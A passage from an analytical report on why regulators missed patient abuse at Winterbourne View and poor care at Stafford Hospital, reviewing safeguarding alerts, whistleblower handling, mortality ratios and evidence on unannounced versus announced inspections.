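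This time the CQC found the hospital failing 10 of the 16 essential standards, which had by then replaced the old ones. The CQC (2011) reported in July that staff did not appear to understand the needs of the people they looked after. The company had recruited people with no background in care and had not always checked their references. Its investigations of staff were not robust. The inspectors considered closing the hospital at once, but decided to give the bodies that paid for the patients' care time to find them somewhere else. They stopped new admissions and made sure extra staff came in, then removed the hospital's registration.

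Some of the evidence had been in the hospital for a year or more. In June 2010 the hospital suspended a support worker for locking a patient between two doors, but did not tell the council or the CQC. That month a nurse who had failed to attend to a patient's wounds left before the company finished investigating, and the company did not report the nurse to the professional regulator. When the CQC's inspectors came in December 2009 and judged staff training almost up to standard, the hospital already had an eight-month-old appraisal in which a support worker described struggling with company policies.

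The CQC blamed the company for this. Amanda Sherlock, its director of operations, said that Castlebeck had "effectively misled us" by not reporting incidents as the law required, and that the CQC could otherwise have acted earlier. This is a fair complaint about the incidents the hospital concealed. But the hospital had reported others, including the broken wrist and one of the broken teeth, and the CQC acknowledged to Flynn that it had not followed up on the outcomes of such reports.

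The CQC's 2011 visits showed that the evidence was there to find, but they are not a fair test of how often similar visits a few years earlier would have found it, because the 2011 inspectors already knew what to look for. Without that knowledge, an inspector who finds an inconsistent account of a restraint in an apparently well-run hospital may put it down to poor record keeping. The 2011 inspectors also had a lot to lose if they missed something, and they were using a different set of standards, one of which dealt with protecting people from abuse.

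Castlebeck's other services offer a slightly better test. The CQC inspected all of them after the broadcast, and Flynn reports that this led to the closure of two more, Rose Villa and a unit near Coventry called Arden Vale. The programme had shown abuse only at Winterbourne View, so the inspectors knew who owned these places but much less about what they would find there. This suggests that a thorough inspection can work when inspectors have only a general suspicion, but these were still not routine visits to hospitals that nobody had reason to doubt.

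### The investigation at Stafford

In July 2007, two Healthcare Commission assessors passed the trust that ran Stafford Hospital on the basis of its documents. The following spring, the Commission began an investigation that took about a year, included more than 300 interviews, and reached a very different conclusion.

This was partly because the assessors only had to decide whether the trust could support its declaration, while the investigators had to find out why so many emergency patients seemed to be dying. The investigators could not answer that from the trust's policies, so they had to ask people what happened when a patient came in.

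The Healthcare Commission's investigators at Stafford also had a warning, but it was much vaguer than the one the CQC's inspectors had at Winterbourne View in 2011. They had only disputed death rates, not a film of staff mistreating patients, and had to discover the poor nursing for themselves. Stafford is therefore better evidence than Winterbourne View that a long, open-ended inquiry can uncover bad care.

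No regulator could investigate every organisation this way. If each investigation took one team a year, the Healthcare Commission would have needed 80 teams to cover 400 NHS organisations every five years, and more to cover private hospitals. It could investigate only a few, and had to choose them using information from other sources.

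## Warnings that were never put together

Regulators could have identified the problems at both hospitals sooner from existing information. Several organisations held parts of it and rarely shared them. Some had enough to act without the rest, but treated each report separately.

### Who knew what about Winterbourne View

Flynn lists 40 safeguarding alerts to South Gloucestershire Council about Winterbourne View, 29 contacts with the police and 78 visits by patients to emergency departments. The police contacts took place between January 2008 and May 2011. Her summary gives the same dates for the alerts, but the council's own review, which she also describes, puts them between October 2007 and April 2011. Either way, the council received about one alert a month.

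| Who | What they had | What they did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Council safeguarding team | 40 alerts | How often staff restrained patients, and how often patients ran away |
| Police | 29 contacts | Many of the occasions when patients ran away |
| Emergency department staff | 78 visits | Whether a patient had been there before, unless someone remembered |
| CQC | The hospital's statutory notifications of serious incidents | Incidents the hospital left out, and how the reported ones ended |
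| NHS commissioners | Contact with the patients they had placed | Most of what happened to everyone else |

Only the hospital and Castlebeck could have seen most of this at once. Castlebeck's figures include 379 restraints in 2010, about one a day, and 129 in the first three months of 2011, about 1.4 a day. These figures were probably too low. For one patient, staff documented 286 incidents in about three years but classed only 12 as serious untoward incidents, the NHS term for events serious enough to need formal investigation. Flynn found no sign that the hospital told the council or the commissioners how often it restrained some patients.

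She thought that the council and the CQC might have acted with more urgency if both had known about the restraints, the police visits, the runaways and the unanswered complaints. But the council's own alerts were reason enough to worry, because 27 of the 40 alleged abuse by staff.

### Forty separate cases

Police or social workers saw the patient in only 19 of the 40 cases. The hospital largely investigated the other 21 itself. Of these, 13 were allegations of abuse by its own staff, almost half of all such allegations.

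Outsiders who got involved often accepted the hospital's account. After a blow pushed two of one patient's teeth into his mouth, a doctor at the dental hospital thought the injury was consistent with a fight. The police said it was clear that staff had punched him, but considered it understandable self-defence and did not interview him. Another patient wanted to complain to the police about an assault by a fellow patient. The police cancelled the interview after a hospital psychiatrist argued that it was not in the public interest. In October 2009 a patient rang the police twice to say that things were "kicking off". An operator spoke to a member of staff, who said everything was in order, and no officers went.

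A woman said a member of staff had assaulted her. She repeated this to a social worker and said she was scared of the staff member. The council closed her case almost six months later because staff denied the assault and there were no witnesses. The only witnesses on a locked ward are usually other staff and other patients, and investigators tended not to believe the patients. The police secured one conviction of a staff member before the Panorama broadcast, for an assault in July 2010 that a colleague had seen and reported.

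A police investigator had explained this problem to the hospital in October 2009, in the letter about the two patients with damaged teeth. Two or more staff usually carry out a restraint, so an allegation becomes their word against that of a patient who is unlikely to make a good witness. The investigator wrote that staff were no doubt aware of this, and urged the hospital to install CCTV. Hospital managers discussed the idea with the CQC and the commissioners, and all of them opposed it on grounds of privacy and dignity. Nobody copied the letter to the council's safeguarding team, which would have learned why so many of its cases were producing no result.

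The council also lost track of cases. At least five times it asked the hospital's managers to investigate an allegation and report back, but they did not produce the report, and the council had no effective system for chasing them. Its staff told the review that they were strongly tempted to close cases quickly to avoid doing work that belonged to the authorities that had placed the patients. They also assumed that local nurses had told the commissioners about problems, but often the nurses had not.

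Council managers did notice one pattern, and arranged a meeting with the hospital and a commissioner about a patient who they believed was making unfounded allegations. Castlebeck took 15 months to analyse one woman's complaints and also found a pattern. Her allegations of assault were often connected with restraint, and the company's theory was that she wanted staff to hold her because it comforted her. Both organisations treated repeated complaints as evidence about the patient, though they could equally have been evidence about the staff, particularly as all but one of the nine reports to the police of staff harming patients involved restraint.

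The consultant who reviewed the council's work also checked 36 of its other safeguarding cases and found generally sound practice. The council's teams therefore knew how to do this work, but something about Winterbourne View made them do it worse. The consultant's explanations included the hospital manager's frequent contact with the team, which had made them trust the hospital more. The team also relied on the hospital for information about patients they had never met. And they saw it as a hospital of last resort for people who could be dangerous, which may have lowered their expectations of how staff would behave.

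### Terry Bryan's email

In August 2010 someone who had worked on the wards emailed Winterbourne View's acting manager to say the hospital had a "cultural problem". The writer described staff needlessly restraining a person three or four times in a day, and pinning a patient to the floor with a chair. That month Terry Bryan started work there as a charge nurse, a senior nurse who runs shifts on a ward.

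On 11 October Bryan sent the acting manager an email headed "I've had enough". He named staff whom he considered aggressive and disrespectful. He wrote that a patient had cut her arm at ten in the evening, that staff had left her untreated all night, and that she had needed 19 stitches the next day. He had also seen two staff restrain a woman who was already lying on the floor with her arms out and not resisting.

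The acting manager told the council about the email on 26 October and forwarded it two days later. The council's safeguarding team replied the next day that it "certainly can't be ignored" and sent him a list of questions. On 12 November the team was still struggling to reach him to arrange a meeting. Four more alerts reached the council on 17 November, and the next day it learned that Bryan had left the hospital. On 29 November, seven weeks after Bryan wrote the email, the council forwarded it to the CQC inspector responsible for Winterbourne View.

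Bryan didn't know who had received his email, and on 6 December he wrote to the CQC himself and attached a copy. The inspector received it two days later. On 31 December Bryan rang the CQC's national call centre, where staff told him they had passed his complaint to the inspector. Nobody at the CQC contacted him to ask what he had seen. In January the CQC published its annual statement on the hospital's detained patients and said it was pleased to note a good level of care from "enthusiastic and caring" staff.

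The council met the acting manager, Castlebeck's operations manager and the CQC on 1 February 2011, 16 weeks after the email. The hospital's managers were given a list of actions, including an internal review of Bryan's concerns. Flynn's entry for the meeting mentions no deadlines. Ten days later a staff member's relative rang the CQC to ask about the hospital's staffing and use of restraint, and the call centre passed the questions to the same inspector. Casey, the undercover reporter, started work at the hospital on 14 February.

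Ashleigh Fox, a newly qualified nurse whom Bryan managed, may also have approached the regulator. She later told a newspaper that she had reported abuse to her manager and been ignored. According to Flynn's chronology, she also phoned the CQC that October, though the CQC has no record of the call. In January 2011 she told the BBC which staff were abusing which patients.

The delay was partly due to workload. The safeguarding team had a vacant post and four other cases of suspected abuse in institutions, and did not tell senior council managers that it was struggling. But the main reason was that each organisation thought another was dealing with the email. The council believed the acting manager was addressing the behaviour of the three or four staff Bryan had named. The CQC assumed that Castlebeck or the council was in touch with Bryan. The Castlebeck managers responsible for the hospital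 also had the email but did not address it.

These assumptions left the matter with the acting manager of the hospital that Bryan was complaining about. Forwarding the email probably felt like acting on it, and whoever received it could see that others already had it, which was a reason to do less. The council could have learned from its own files that the hospital had failed to finish earlier investigations, but the staff handling the email did not know this.

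### Stafford's death rates

At Stafford the best-known warning was a statistic, the hospital standardised mortality ratio. Brian Jarman of Imperial College London developed it, and a company called Dr Foster published the results for English hospitals. It compares the number of patients who died with the number that would be expected if the hospital's patients had died at the national rate for people of similar age, diagnosis and other characteristics:

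ratio = (observed deaths ÷ expected deaths) × 100

Suppose a hospital admits 1,000 patients who each have a 2% risk of dying and 200 who each have a 10% risk. The expected number of deaths is 20 + 20 = 40. If 50 patients die, the ratio is 50 ÷ 40 × 100 = 125, which means 25% more deaths than expected.

In April 2007 Dr Foster published a mortality ratio of 127 for Mid Staffordshire for 2005/06. During 2007 the Healthcare Commission also received a series of alerts about high death rates for particular conditions at the trust. Its investigators later found that deaths among adults admitted as emergencies were between 27% and 45% higher than expected in the three years from 2005/06.

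The trust attributed its high ratio to coding, the work of turning patients' notes into the standard categories from which statisticians calculate expected deaths. This was plausible, because the trust did have problems with its coding and such problems can raise the ratio. Suppose the coders in the example above miss the serious illnesses of half of the 200 high-risk patients, so that those 100 appear to have a 2% risk. Expected deaths fall to 32, and the same 50 deaths give a ratio of 156, although care has not changed.

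The regional strategic health authority, which had several hospitals with high ratios, commissioned researchers at the University of Birmingham to examine the method. They argued that differences in how hospitals recorded patients' illnesses could distort the ratios. This was a serious criticism of the method in general, and it was debated for years, but it could not establish that patients at Stafford were getting good care, because a hospital can have both bad coding and bad nursing. To find out which was responsible for the high ratio at Stafford, somebody had to read the notes of patients who had died and see what happened to people on the wards. The Healthcare Commission was not satisfied with the trust's answers to its alerts, and decided to investigate.

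People also disagreed about how to turn the ratio into a number of deaths. Subtracting the expected deaths from the observed ones gives the "excess deaths", 10 in the first example. A draft of the Healthcare Commission's report contained an estimate of 400 to 1,200 excess deaths for Stafford. The Commission left the estimate out of the published version, but the press obtained it and often reported it as the number of patients the hospital had killed.

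The figure cannot support that claim. The expected number is a national average, so many ordinary hospitals have some excess deaths in any year, and coding errors can add more. Patients can also die because of poor care in a hospital with a low ratio. Francis concluded in his first inquiry that it would be unsafe to infer any particular number of avoidable deaths from the statistics. Jarman continued to defend the ratio as a sign that a hospital needed investigating. These positions are compatible, because a ratio too uncertain for counting avoidable deaths can still be good enough for choosing which hospitals to investigate.

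### Stafford's other warnings

There were several other signs of problems at the trust, and most of them did not depend on coding. In 2006 a peer review by clinicians from other hospitals raised serious concerns about the trust's care of critically ill children. In January 2007 a Royal College of Surgeons report commissioned by the trust described the trust's surgical department as "dysfunctional". The trust also scored poorly compared with other trusts in the national staff survey. In October 2007 Helene Donnelly, a nurse in the emergency department, reported that senior nurses were pressing staff to falsify waiting times. Francis found that the trust did not deal with her report properly.

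The trust's board saw the number and type of complaints but little of what patients and relatives had written. The number of complaints can stay roughly the same from month to month while the care they describe gets worse. The board would have learned from even a few letters that patients were being left in soiled sheets, which a category such as "nursing care" was unlikely to reveal.

Monitor approved Mid Staffordshire as a foundation trust on 1 February 2008. By then the Healthcare Commission was worried enough about the trust's death rates to be considering an investigation, which it announced the following month, but it had not told Monitor. William Moyes, who ran Monitor, told Francis's second inquiry that Monitor would not have approved the trust if it had known.

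Even without the Commission's help, Monitor had a reason to ask more about the wards. The trust had set out to save about £10 million in 2006/07, largely by cutting posts. This improved the finances that Monitor was assessing, but it also meant fewer nurses on wards that were already short of them. A regulator responsible for care should have treated the savings as a warning. Once Monitor had approved the trust, the trust's managers had another favourable external assessment to cite.

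### How much the warnings should have counted for

The important warnings are easy to pick out in hindsight. In 2009 a safeguarding officer had a large number of alerts about many services, most of which were not hiding systematic abuse. Winterbourne View took patients whom other services had found hard to manage, so some fights, injuries and police visits were to be expected. Many of the 78 emergency visits were for epileptic seizures. The council had no similar hospital nearby to compare it with, so it could not easily tell whether 40 alerts was a lot.

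The alerts were also harder to interpret because most came from the hospital itself. A provider that reports its own problems may be more honest and watchful than one that reports none, and if councils treated every alert as evidence against the provider, managers would soon stop sending them. Councils therefore have good reason not to punish a hospital for its number of alerts, and this reasoning probably explains much of the council's trust in Winterbourne View.

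The CQC made a similar argument in its internal review. According to *Lessons for the regulator from their involvement in Winterbourne View*, a guest article by the social care editor Jim Kennedy, the review accepted that the CQC had failed in its response to Bryan, but concluded that nothing in the pattern of reported incidents would have led it to different judgments about the hospital. This may be true of the reports the CQC had. But the hospital had left incidents out, and the CQC had not found out how the reported ones ended, so it lacked much of the important information.

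A rough calculation with invented figures helps to explain why a single warning sign is weak evidence and why it is worth combining several. Suppose that one in 50 hospitals of this kind is abusive, and that an abusive hospital is five times as likely as a decent one to have a high number of alerts. A hospital with many alerts then has only about a 9% chance of being abusive, because the odds have risen from 1:49 to 5:49. Now suppose the hospital also has two more signs of the same strength, such as frequent police visits and a detailed complaint from a nurse. If the three signs are independent, the odds rise to 125:49, a chance of about 72%.

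The real signs were not all independent. In December 2010, a member of staff broke a patient's nose with a head-butt. The council, the police and the CQC each recorded the incident, so adding up their records would have counted it three times. This made the combined evidence weaker than in the example. Still, Bryan's email, the damaged teeth and the European Lifestyles workers' reports were signs from different people about different events. Together they justified sending somebody to interview the patients and staff, which needs much less certainty than closing a hospital.

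What happened after the alerts was more informative than how many there were. A watchful provider investigates the incidents it reports and can explain what it found. Winterbourne View failed to deliver reports that the council had asked for, and investigations stopped without a decision. The council could have checked this without comparing the hospital with others or getting information from the police.

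### What the CQC changed

The Care Quality Commission (CQC) announced its reforms when the serious case review appeared in August 2012. According to its *CQC publishes report of investigation into concerns raised by Winterbourne View* (2012), it had set up a specialist team for whistleblowers and a system to make sure that somebody followed up every contact, and had adopted all 13 recommendations of its internal review. Its chair, Jo Williams, said that whistleblowers had contacted the CQC about 50 times a month before Winterbourne View and were now doing so more than 500 times a month.

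The Department of Health let the CQC hire 250 more inspectors so that it could inspect most hospitals, care homes and home care services at least once a year. The CQC also began to treat hospitals like Winterbourne View as high-risk, and inspected 150 services for people with learning disabilities without notice.

The tenfold rise in contacts suggests that many care workers had known about problems without telling the regulator. Publicity probably caused part of the rise, since millions of people had heard about a nurse who wrote to the CQC and got no reply. Some of the new contacts may have been about minor matters. The CQC did not say how many led to an inspection or uncovered harm, which would be a better measure of whether the reform worked.

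More contacts also mean more work for the people judging them. At 500 a month, the team would receive more than 20 every working day, and a detailed letter like Bryan's could again get lost. A rule that somebody must follow up each contact directly addresses what happened to him, but it does less about the 40 alerts, each of which somebody did handle in some way. To act on those, somebody had to read the whole file on one hospital and have the authority to respond, including inside the CQC. Jim Kennedy reported that the internal review also found failures to share information between the CQC's own departments. A few years later, the CQC did not publish a critical report by one of its inspectors on another hospital, Whorlton Hall.

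## Do surprise visits find more?

After the Panorama film, the CQC inspected 150 services for people with learning disabilities without notice. Regulators often turn to surprise visits when their inspectors have missed something. The two main arguments for them are that inspectors see ordinary care because nobody has had time to prepare, and that a provider that could be inspected on any day has to meet the standards every day.

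If the threat of a surprise visit keeps providers ready all year, inspectors who arrive without notice will find less wrong, which makes it harder to test whether surprise visits find more. A study that finds no difference between announced and unannounced visits could mean that surprise doesn't help inspectors, or that the threat has already improved care. To tell which, it helps to know whether the providers in the study were already subject to surprise visits.

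### The Danish trial

The strongest test of the first claim comes from Denmark, where a national institute accredits hospitals by checking them against agreed standards. It used to give notice of its inspections, which accreditors call surveys. Doctors complained that preparing for them took time away from patients, so the institute's board paid for a trial to help it decide whether to switch to surprise visits.

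*Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017) describes a trial to which the institute invited all 30 public hospitals in the country. Twenty-three took part, including five psychiatric hospitals. The researchers randomly assigned 12 to unannounced surveys and 11 to announced ones. This is a cluster-randomised trial because whole hospitals are assigned at random, and the ratings from each hospital form a cluster.

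The researchers misled the hospitals to keep the unannounced surveys a surprise. They gave every hospital a date for a meeting with its managers and let it assume that the survey would take place in the two days before. Surveyors came when expected at the 11 announced hospitals, but about three months early at the other 12. Simonsen, Olesen and colleagues (2015) explained in the trial plan, *Unannounced or announced periodic hospital surveys*, that hospitals expecting a surprise might otherwise have prepared for one.

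Nine experienced surveyors worked in pairs of one doctor and one nurse, and every surveyor made both kinds of visit. They rated each department they visited on 113 indicators, mostly on a four-point scale from "consistent implementation" to "failure of implementation". This produced 16,202 ratings, or about 700 for each hospital.

| | Unannounced | Announced |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 12 | 11 |
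| Ratings | 8,519 | 7,683 |
| Ratings below "consistent implementation" | 340 (4.0%) | 271 (3.5%) |
| "Failure of implementation" on the four-point scale | 103 of 8,056 (1.3%) | 65 of 7,261 (0.9%) |

After adjusting for the mix of indicators, the researchers found that the share of ratings showing consistent implementation was 0.6 percentage points lower at the hospitals inspected without notice. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2.51 points lower to 1.31 points higher, so the data were compatible with no difference. The researchers had expected the surprise visits to find about five points more non-compliance. They also found no significant difference when they looked separately at six standards critical to patients' safety.

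The trial had some unusual strengths. The researchers chose the dates and survey teams at random, and the surveyors did not know which hospitals were in which group until shortly before the visits. Denmark kept its announced surveys, according to *Short-Notice and Unannounced Survey Methods*, a 2017 review by Hinchcliff, Glennie and colleagues for the Australian body that coordinates hospital accreditation.

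### Why the Danish result may not apply to abuse

The institute had agreed not to publish the trial's results or let them affect a hospital's accreditation, so managers who knew the inspection date had no formal reason to prepare for it. Simonsen and colleagues warned in advance that hospitals with and without notice might therefore behave alike, which would make the trial underestimate the effect of surprise. The researchers later heard rumours that hospitals had agreed to do nothing, but could not confirm them. Castlebeck had a much stronger reason to use any notice it got, because it was charging an average of £3,500 a week for each patient at a hospital that the regulator could close.

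There was also little for the surveyors to find, since about 96% of ratings in both groups were at the top level. A trial like this measures the average hospital, while a regulator looking for abuse is trying to find the worst one. If one department in the unannounced group had been hiding serious neglect and the surveyors had marked it down on 40 indicators, the group's result would have changed by about half a percentage point, well within the trial's margin of error.

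The trial could not rule out that surprise visits find about 70% more shortfalls than announced ones. Announced visits found shortfalls in 3.5% of ratings, and at the edge of the published interval, surprise visits would find another 2.5 percentage points.

The interval itself may be too narrow, because ratings from the same hospital were more alike than the researchers had planned for. Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation, which is 0 if two ratings from the same hospital are no more alike than two from different hospitals, and 1 if they are always identical. The researchers planned for 0.01 and found 0.11. This sounds like a small error, but a standard formula shows how much information it costs:

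design effect = 1 + (ratings per hospital − 1) × intraclass correlation

The researchers planned for a correlation of 0.01 between ratings from the same hospital, but it was 0.11. With about 704 ratings per hospital, this raises the design effect from 8 to 78. Dividing the 16,202 ratings by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent ratings, which is about 2,000 under the plan but only about 200 in practice. A rough calculation from 200 ratings gives a margin of about five points either way, enough to include the difference the researchers were looking for. They instead resampled the 23 hospitals 100 times, but 22 of those runs did not produce a usable answer.

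Finally, the indicators measured how well the hospitals organised their work, and 102 of the 113 concerned whether staff followed the hospital's guidelines on matters such as identifying patients correctly and giving them the right medicines. These indicators assessed care more directly than the Healthcare Commission's checks of policies in England, but a hospital could meet them even if a nurse who gave medicines correctly was also hitting patients. The trial is therefore good evidence that surprise makes little difference to a routine survey of well-run hospitals, but weak evidence about places like Winterbourne View.

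### Other comparisons of notice and surprise

In 2009 two Australian accreditation agencies tried giving two days' notice of surveys, instead of the usual four months in the hospital programme and a year for general practices. *An empirical test of short notice surveys in two accreditation programmes*, by Greenfield, Moldovan and colleagues, compared the results for 20 healthcare organisations and seven general practices with those of their most recent ordinary surveys. The ratings were similar overall, but more organisations fell below the threshold for accreditation. They did worse on clinical standards in particular, with less change on administrative ones.

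This is weak evidence that surprise visits find more, because the organisations were volunteers and were not randomised. The short-notice survey always came second, so standards may have slipped since the previous one. An organisation that only just passed last time, perhaps on a good day, will also tend to do a little worse next time, however much notice it gets. Hinchcliff and colleagues considered the study's design questionable and its sample too small for reliable conclusions, even though Hinchcliff was a co-author of the study.

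The pilots shortened the warning to two days, which is still enough time to tidy a ward, complete missing records and put the best staff on duty. Their results may therefore understate what unannounced visits would have found.

Dutch researchers compared the two kinds of visit in *Unannounced, compared with announced inspections* (Klerks, Ketelaars and Robben, 2013). They found only three relevant earlier articles. Inspectors then visited a group of nursing homes unannounced, and later visited the same homes with notice. The unannounced visits did not reveal more risks, or different ones, but they gave inspectors better insight into the quality of care. The researchers thought announced visits were better for judging a home's organisation and whether it had what it needed to provide good care.

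The announced visits came second, which could have biased this comparison in either direction. Homes might have fixed their problems by then, making announced visits look worse at finding risks than they are, or inspectors might have known where to look, making them look better. The finding is still plausible, because an inspector can learn a lot about how staff treat residents without finding anything that counts as a new risk. It also fits the Australian results, where short notice made more difference to clinical standards than to administrative ones.

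Hinchcliff and colleagues describe a study, published by Fiene in 1996, in which inspectors made unannounced visits to a random sample of American childcare centres and compared the results with announced inspections from the previous six months. Centres that had done well in the announced inspections did about as well again, but those that had done badly did even worse. If health services follow the same pattern, surprise visits would make a large difference at bad hospitals, even if an average across mostly good hospitals showed little difference, as in Denmark.

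Fiene concluded that surprise visits were worth using for poor performers and might be inefficient for everyone else. This is sensible if a regulator can identify the poor performers from announced visits. The regulator could not have identified Winterbourne View as a poor performer from the announced inspection of December 2009, when the hospital failed none of the 23 standards that inspectors checked.

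Surprise visits can find serious problems in services for disabled people. In 2013 Dutch inspectors visited 44 care homes for people with learning disabilities without notice, according to DutchNews' *Handicapped still not receiving good care* (2013). They rated the homes on safety, restraint and the quality of staff and management, and judged that 64% fell below the minimum level, compared with 42% in 2007. Nobody made announced visits to the same homes for comparison, so the high failure rate may have more to do with the homes, or with what the inspectors looked at, than with the lack of notice.

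### Do providers stay ready?

The Danish trial could not test the second claim, that the threat of a surprise visit keeps hospitals ready, because Denmark had never used unannounced surveys. In the United States, the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, switched to unannounced visits in 2006 and makes them every 18 to 36 months. If the claim is right, patients in these hospitals should do about as well during inspections as at other times.

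*Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared deaths among patients admitted during the week of a survey with deaths among those admitted in the three weeks before and after. It used records from Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, for 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012. The 30-day death rate was 7.03% for patients admitted in survey weeks and 7.21% for those admitted in the other weeks. After adjustment, the difference was 0.12 percentage points (confidence interval 0.01 to 0.22). In major teaching hospitals, the rate was 5.93% in survey weeks and 6.41% in the other weeks.

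These differences are small, but they apply to many patients. If the surveys caused the drop, they prevented about 290 deaths among the 245,000 patients admitted in survey weeks, though the interval runs from about 25 to 540. The researchers also shuffled the survey dates at random 1,000 times, and the real drop was larger than 99.5% of the results from the shuffled dates.

It is less clear what staff did differently. The researchers found no significant change in length of stay, the rate of a common hospital infection, deaths after cardiac arrest, or two standard measures of patient safety. According to Miller's *Under Scrutiny*, an article for Harvard Medical School, the effect did not seem tied to anything inspectors concentrate on. The researchers suggested that staff were simply more vigilant. In Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Patients' chance of dying decreases during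 hospital inspections*, Barnett compared it with drivers slowing down when they see a police officer. Jena had thought the visits might make care worse because they are "an enormous fire drill" for hospitals, as he put it in Medical Xpress' *Hospital patients less likely to die* (2017).

This counts against both claims for surprise visits. If staff gave patients better care than usual once they knew inspectors were in the building, the inspectors did not see ordinary care, even though nobody had known the date. The improvement would also mean that the hospitals had not been completely ready beforehand. The Joint Commission responded by urging hospitals to treat every week as survey week (Becker's Hospital Review, *Patient mortality drops during inspections*).

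But the study doesn't show that the threat of a surprise visit has no effect. Care in the other weeks might have been worse still if hospitals had known their dates in advance, and the study had no comparison group of hospitals with announced surveys. There is also little evidence on inspection in general. Cochrane, which reviews medical research, found only two studies of whether outside inspection improves care and judged the effect unclear (*Can third-party inspections of whether healthcare organisations are fulfilling mandatory standards*).

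Being watched probably reduces abuse more than deaths, because a support worker who hits patients can stop for an afternoon, while hospital staff cannot easily lower a death rate in a week.

There is better evidence that unannounced visits save work. Klerks and colleagues found signs that they reduced the burden of regulation on nursing homes. In *Short-notice (48 hours) ACCREDITATION trial in Australia*, Uren, Vidakovic and colleagues (2019) report that staff at one healthcare organisation thought preparing for an accreditation survey took about 21% of staff resources under the usual arrangements, and between 6% and 10% with 48 hours' notice. These are staff's impressions, but they matter because complaints about the burden of inspection helped to end an earlier English regulator.

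### When the surprise leaks

Hospitals can anticipate some unannounced visits. Toffolutti, McKee and Stuckler (2017), in *Evidence Points To 'Gaming' At Hospitals*, matched the dates of cleanliness inspections at 205 NHS hospitals in England with surveys in which patients had rated how clean their hospital was. The surveys were a good check on the inspections because they did not depend on what the inspectors saw. The share of patients who gave the top rating was 10 percentage points higher on average in months with an inspection than in other months, according to the University of Oxford, where some of the researchers worked.

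These inspections were supposed to be unannounced. Yet the ratings were between 2.5 and 11 points higher just before and during an inspection than afterwards, according to HEFMA's *Oxford study accuses NHS of 'gaming' over cleanliness standards*. Hospitals could hardly have cleaned more thoroughly before a visit unless somebody knew or guessed it was coming. The researchers concluded that hospitals were gaming the inspections, and linked the pattern especially to hospitals that outsourced their cleaning.

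Providers can also plan for a visit without knowing its date. In the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Gerbrands en Agema* (2017), a set of written questions in the lower house of the Dutch parliament, two members raised the case of Careyn, a nursing home company, and asked whether a special script for inspection visits could serve any purpose except to mislead the inspectors. Such a script works just as well for an unannounced visit if whoever answers the door knows whom to call.

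Careyn came up again in the Tweede Kamer's 2018–19 session, after the television programme Zembla reported that the company had misled inspectors. Members asked why the inspectorate had announced its visit. The minister replied that inspectors came unannounced as often as possible, but sometimes gave notice so they could see patients' records or speak to particular people. These are reasonable grounds, since an inspector who wants to meet a patient's parents, who may live far away, has to arrange it.

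Inspectors can still surprise a provider during an announced visit. In the 2012–13 session, the Dutch government told the Tweede Kamer that inspectors often left the agreed programme to walk around other wards and talk to staff and visiting relatives they had not arranged to see. About a third of general visits at that time were unannounced. A provider that knows the date can prepare a ward, a set of files and a few reliable members of staff, but preparing every ward and every relative is much harder. An inspector who chooses whom to talk to after arriving therefore gets some of the benefit of an unannounced visit.

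### What seven visits are worth

A regulator can also try to find more by visiting more often. The following calculation is only an illustration, since no study has measured the probabilities in it. Suppose that staff at a hospital are abusing patients, and each visit has a probability q of detecting it. A single visit misses it with probability 1 − q. If the visits are independent, n of them all miss it with probability (1 − q)^n, so the chance that at least one detects it is

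1 − (1 − q)^n

| Chance that one visit detects abuse (q) | 3 visits | 7 visits | 14 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 30% | 51% |
| 10% | 27% | 52% | 77% |
| 20% | 49% | 79% | 96% |

Regulators' staff went to Winterbourne View at least seven times before the BBC did. If each visit had a 5% chance of detecting the abuse, about 70% of such hospitals would get through seven visits undetected. If the chance per visit were 20%, about 21% would. Winterbourne View's record is not enough to determine which figure is closer to the truth, because the hospital became famous as one that inspectors had missed. To estimate the chance of detection per visit, a researcher would also have to count the abusive hospitals that inspectors caught early.

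The real chance of detection is lower than the formula gives, because the visits are not independent. Inspectors who use the same method miss the same things each time. Suppose q still averages 20%, but each visit has a 40% chance of detecting abuse in half of abusive hospitals and no chance in the other half, where staff never hurt anyone in front of a stranger. Seven visits would then detect abuse in 0.5 × (1 − 0.6^7), or about 49%, of abusive hospitals instead of 79%, and no number of visits could raise this above 50%.

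In this example, an eighth visit of the same kind would raise the overall chance of detecting abuse by about half a percentage point. Using a different method once would raise it by ten points, if that method had a 20% chance of detecting abuse in the hospitals where visits always fail. The numbers are invented, but the comparison holds whenever a method has failed several times for the same reason.

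An inspector who has read a favourable report from an earlier visit is likely to be less suspicious. But repeated visits could help if the same inspector came back each time, because patients might come to trust them enough to talk.

Surprise visits probably make inspectors more likely to find abuse at some hospitals, particularly those where managers would otherwise hide things beforehand. They help much less where staff behave well whenever an outsider is in the room, and they don't help inspectors recognise what they see. The Healthcare Commission's inspectors gave Winterbourne View no notice in December 2008 and still missed the abuse. The CQC's inspectors also came unannounced in May 2011, but they already knew what the BBC had alleged.

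## Watching care directly: observation, conversation and hidden cameras

In structured observation, an inspector chooses a few people, watches them for a set time and records what happens to each of them under fixed rules. CQC inspectors use a version called the Short Observational Framework for Inspection (SOFI). It doesn't require the provider's files, and the people being observed don't have to speak or complain.

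The Commission for Social Care Inspection, which inspected care homes in England until the CQC replaced it in 2009, developed SOFI with the University of Bradford. Its inspectors began using the method in December 2006. Seven months later, the Healthcare Commission's assessors accepted, without visiting any wards, that those at Stafford were clean.

### Dementia Care Mapping

SOFI is a shorter version of Dementia Care Mapping, which the psychologist Tom Kitwood and his colleagues at Bradford began developing in the late 1980s. According to *Proposing a multi-method phenomenological approach in exploring the perceived daily life experiences*, Kitwood thought that whether someone is treated as a person has testable consequences.

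A trained observer, called a mapper, sits in a communal room and gives each resident two codes every five minutes. One describes what the person is doing, from a list of 23 behaviours, according to *A Pilot Study of the Impact of NHS Patient Transportation*. The other is a number for the person's mood and engagement. *Individual music therapy for managing neuropsychiatric symptoms for people with dementia* used a scale from −5 to +5 and calculated an overall wellbeing score for each resident. One of the behaviours is being "unresponded to", which always gets a low number. Mappers also note anything staff do that raises or lowers a resident's wellbeing.

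Mapping takes a lot of time. For *Nursing home care for people with dementia and residents' quality of life*, the researchers planned to have a mapper watch six residents for two three-hour periods. The mapper usually goes over the results with staff afterwards so that they can change how they work, which suits a home that wants to improve. Inspectors needed something quicker that would also work in a home that did not want their help.

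### What a SOFI inspector records

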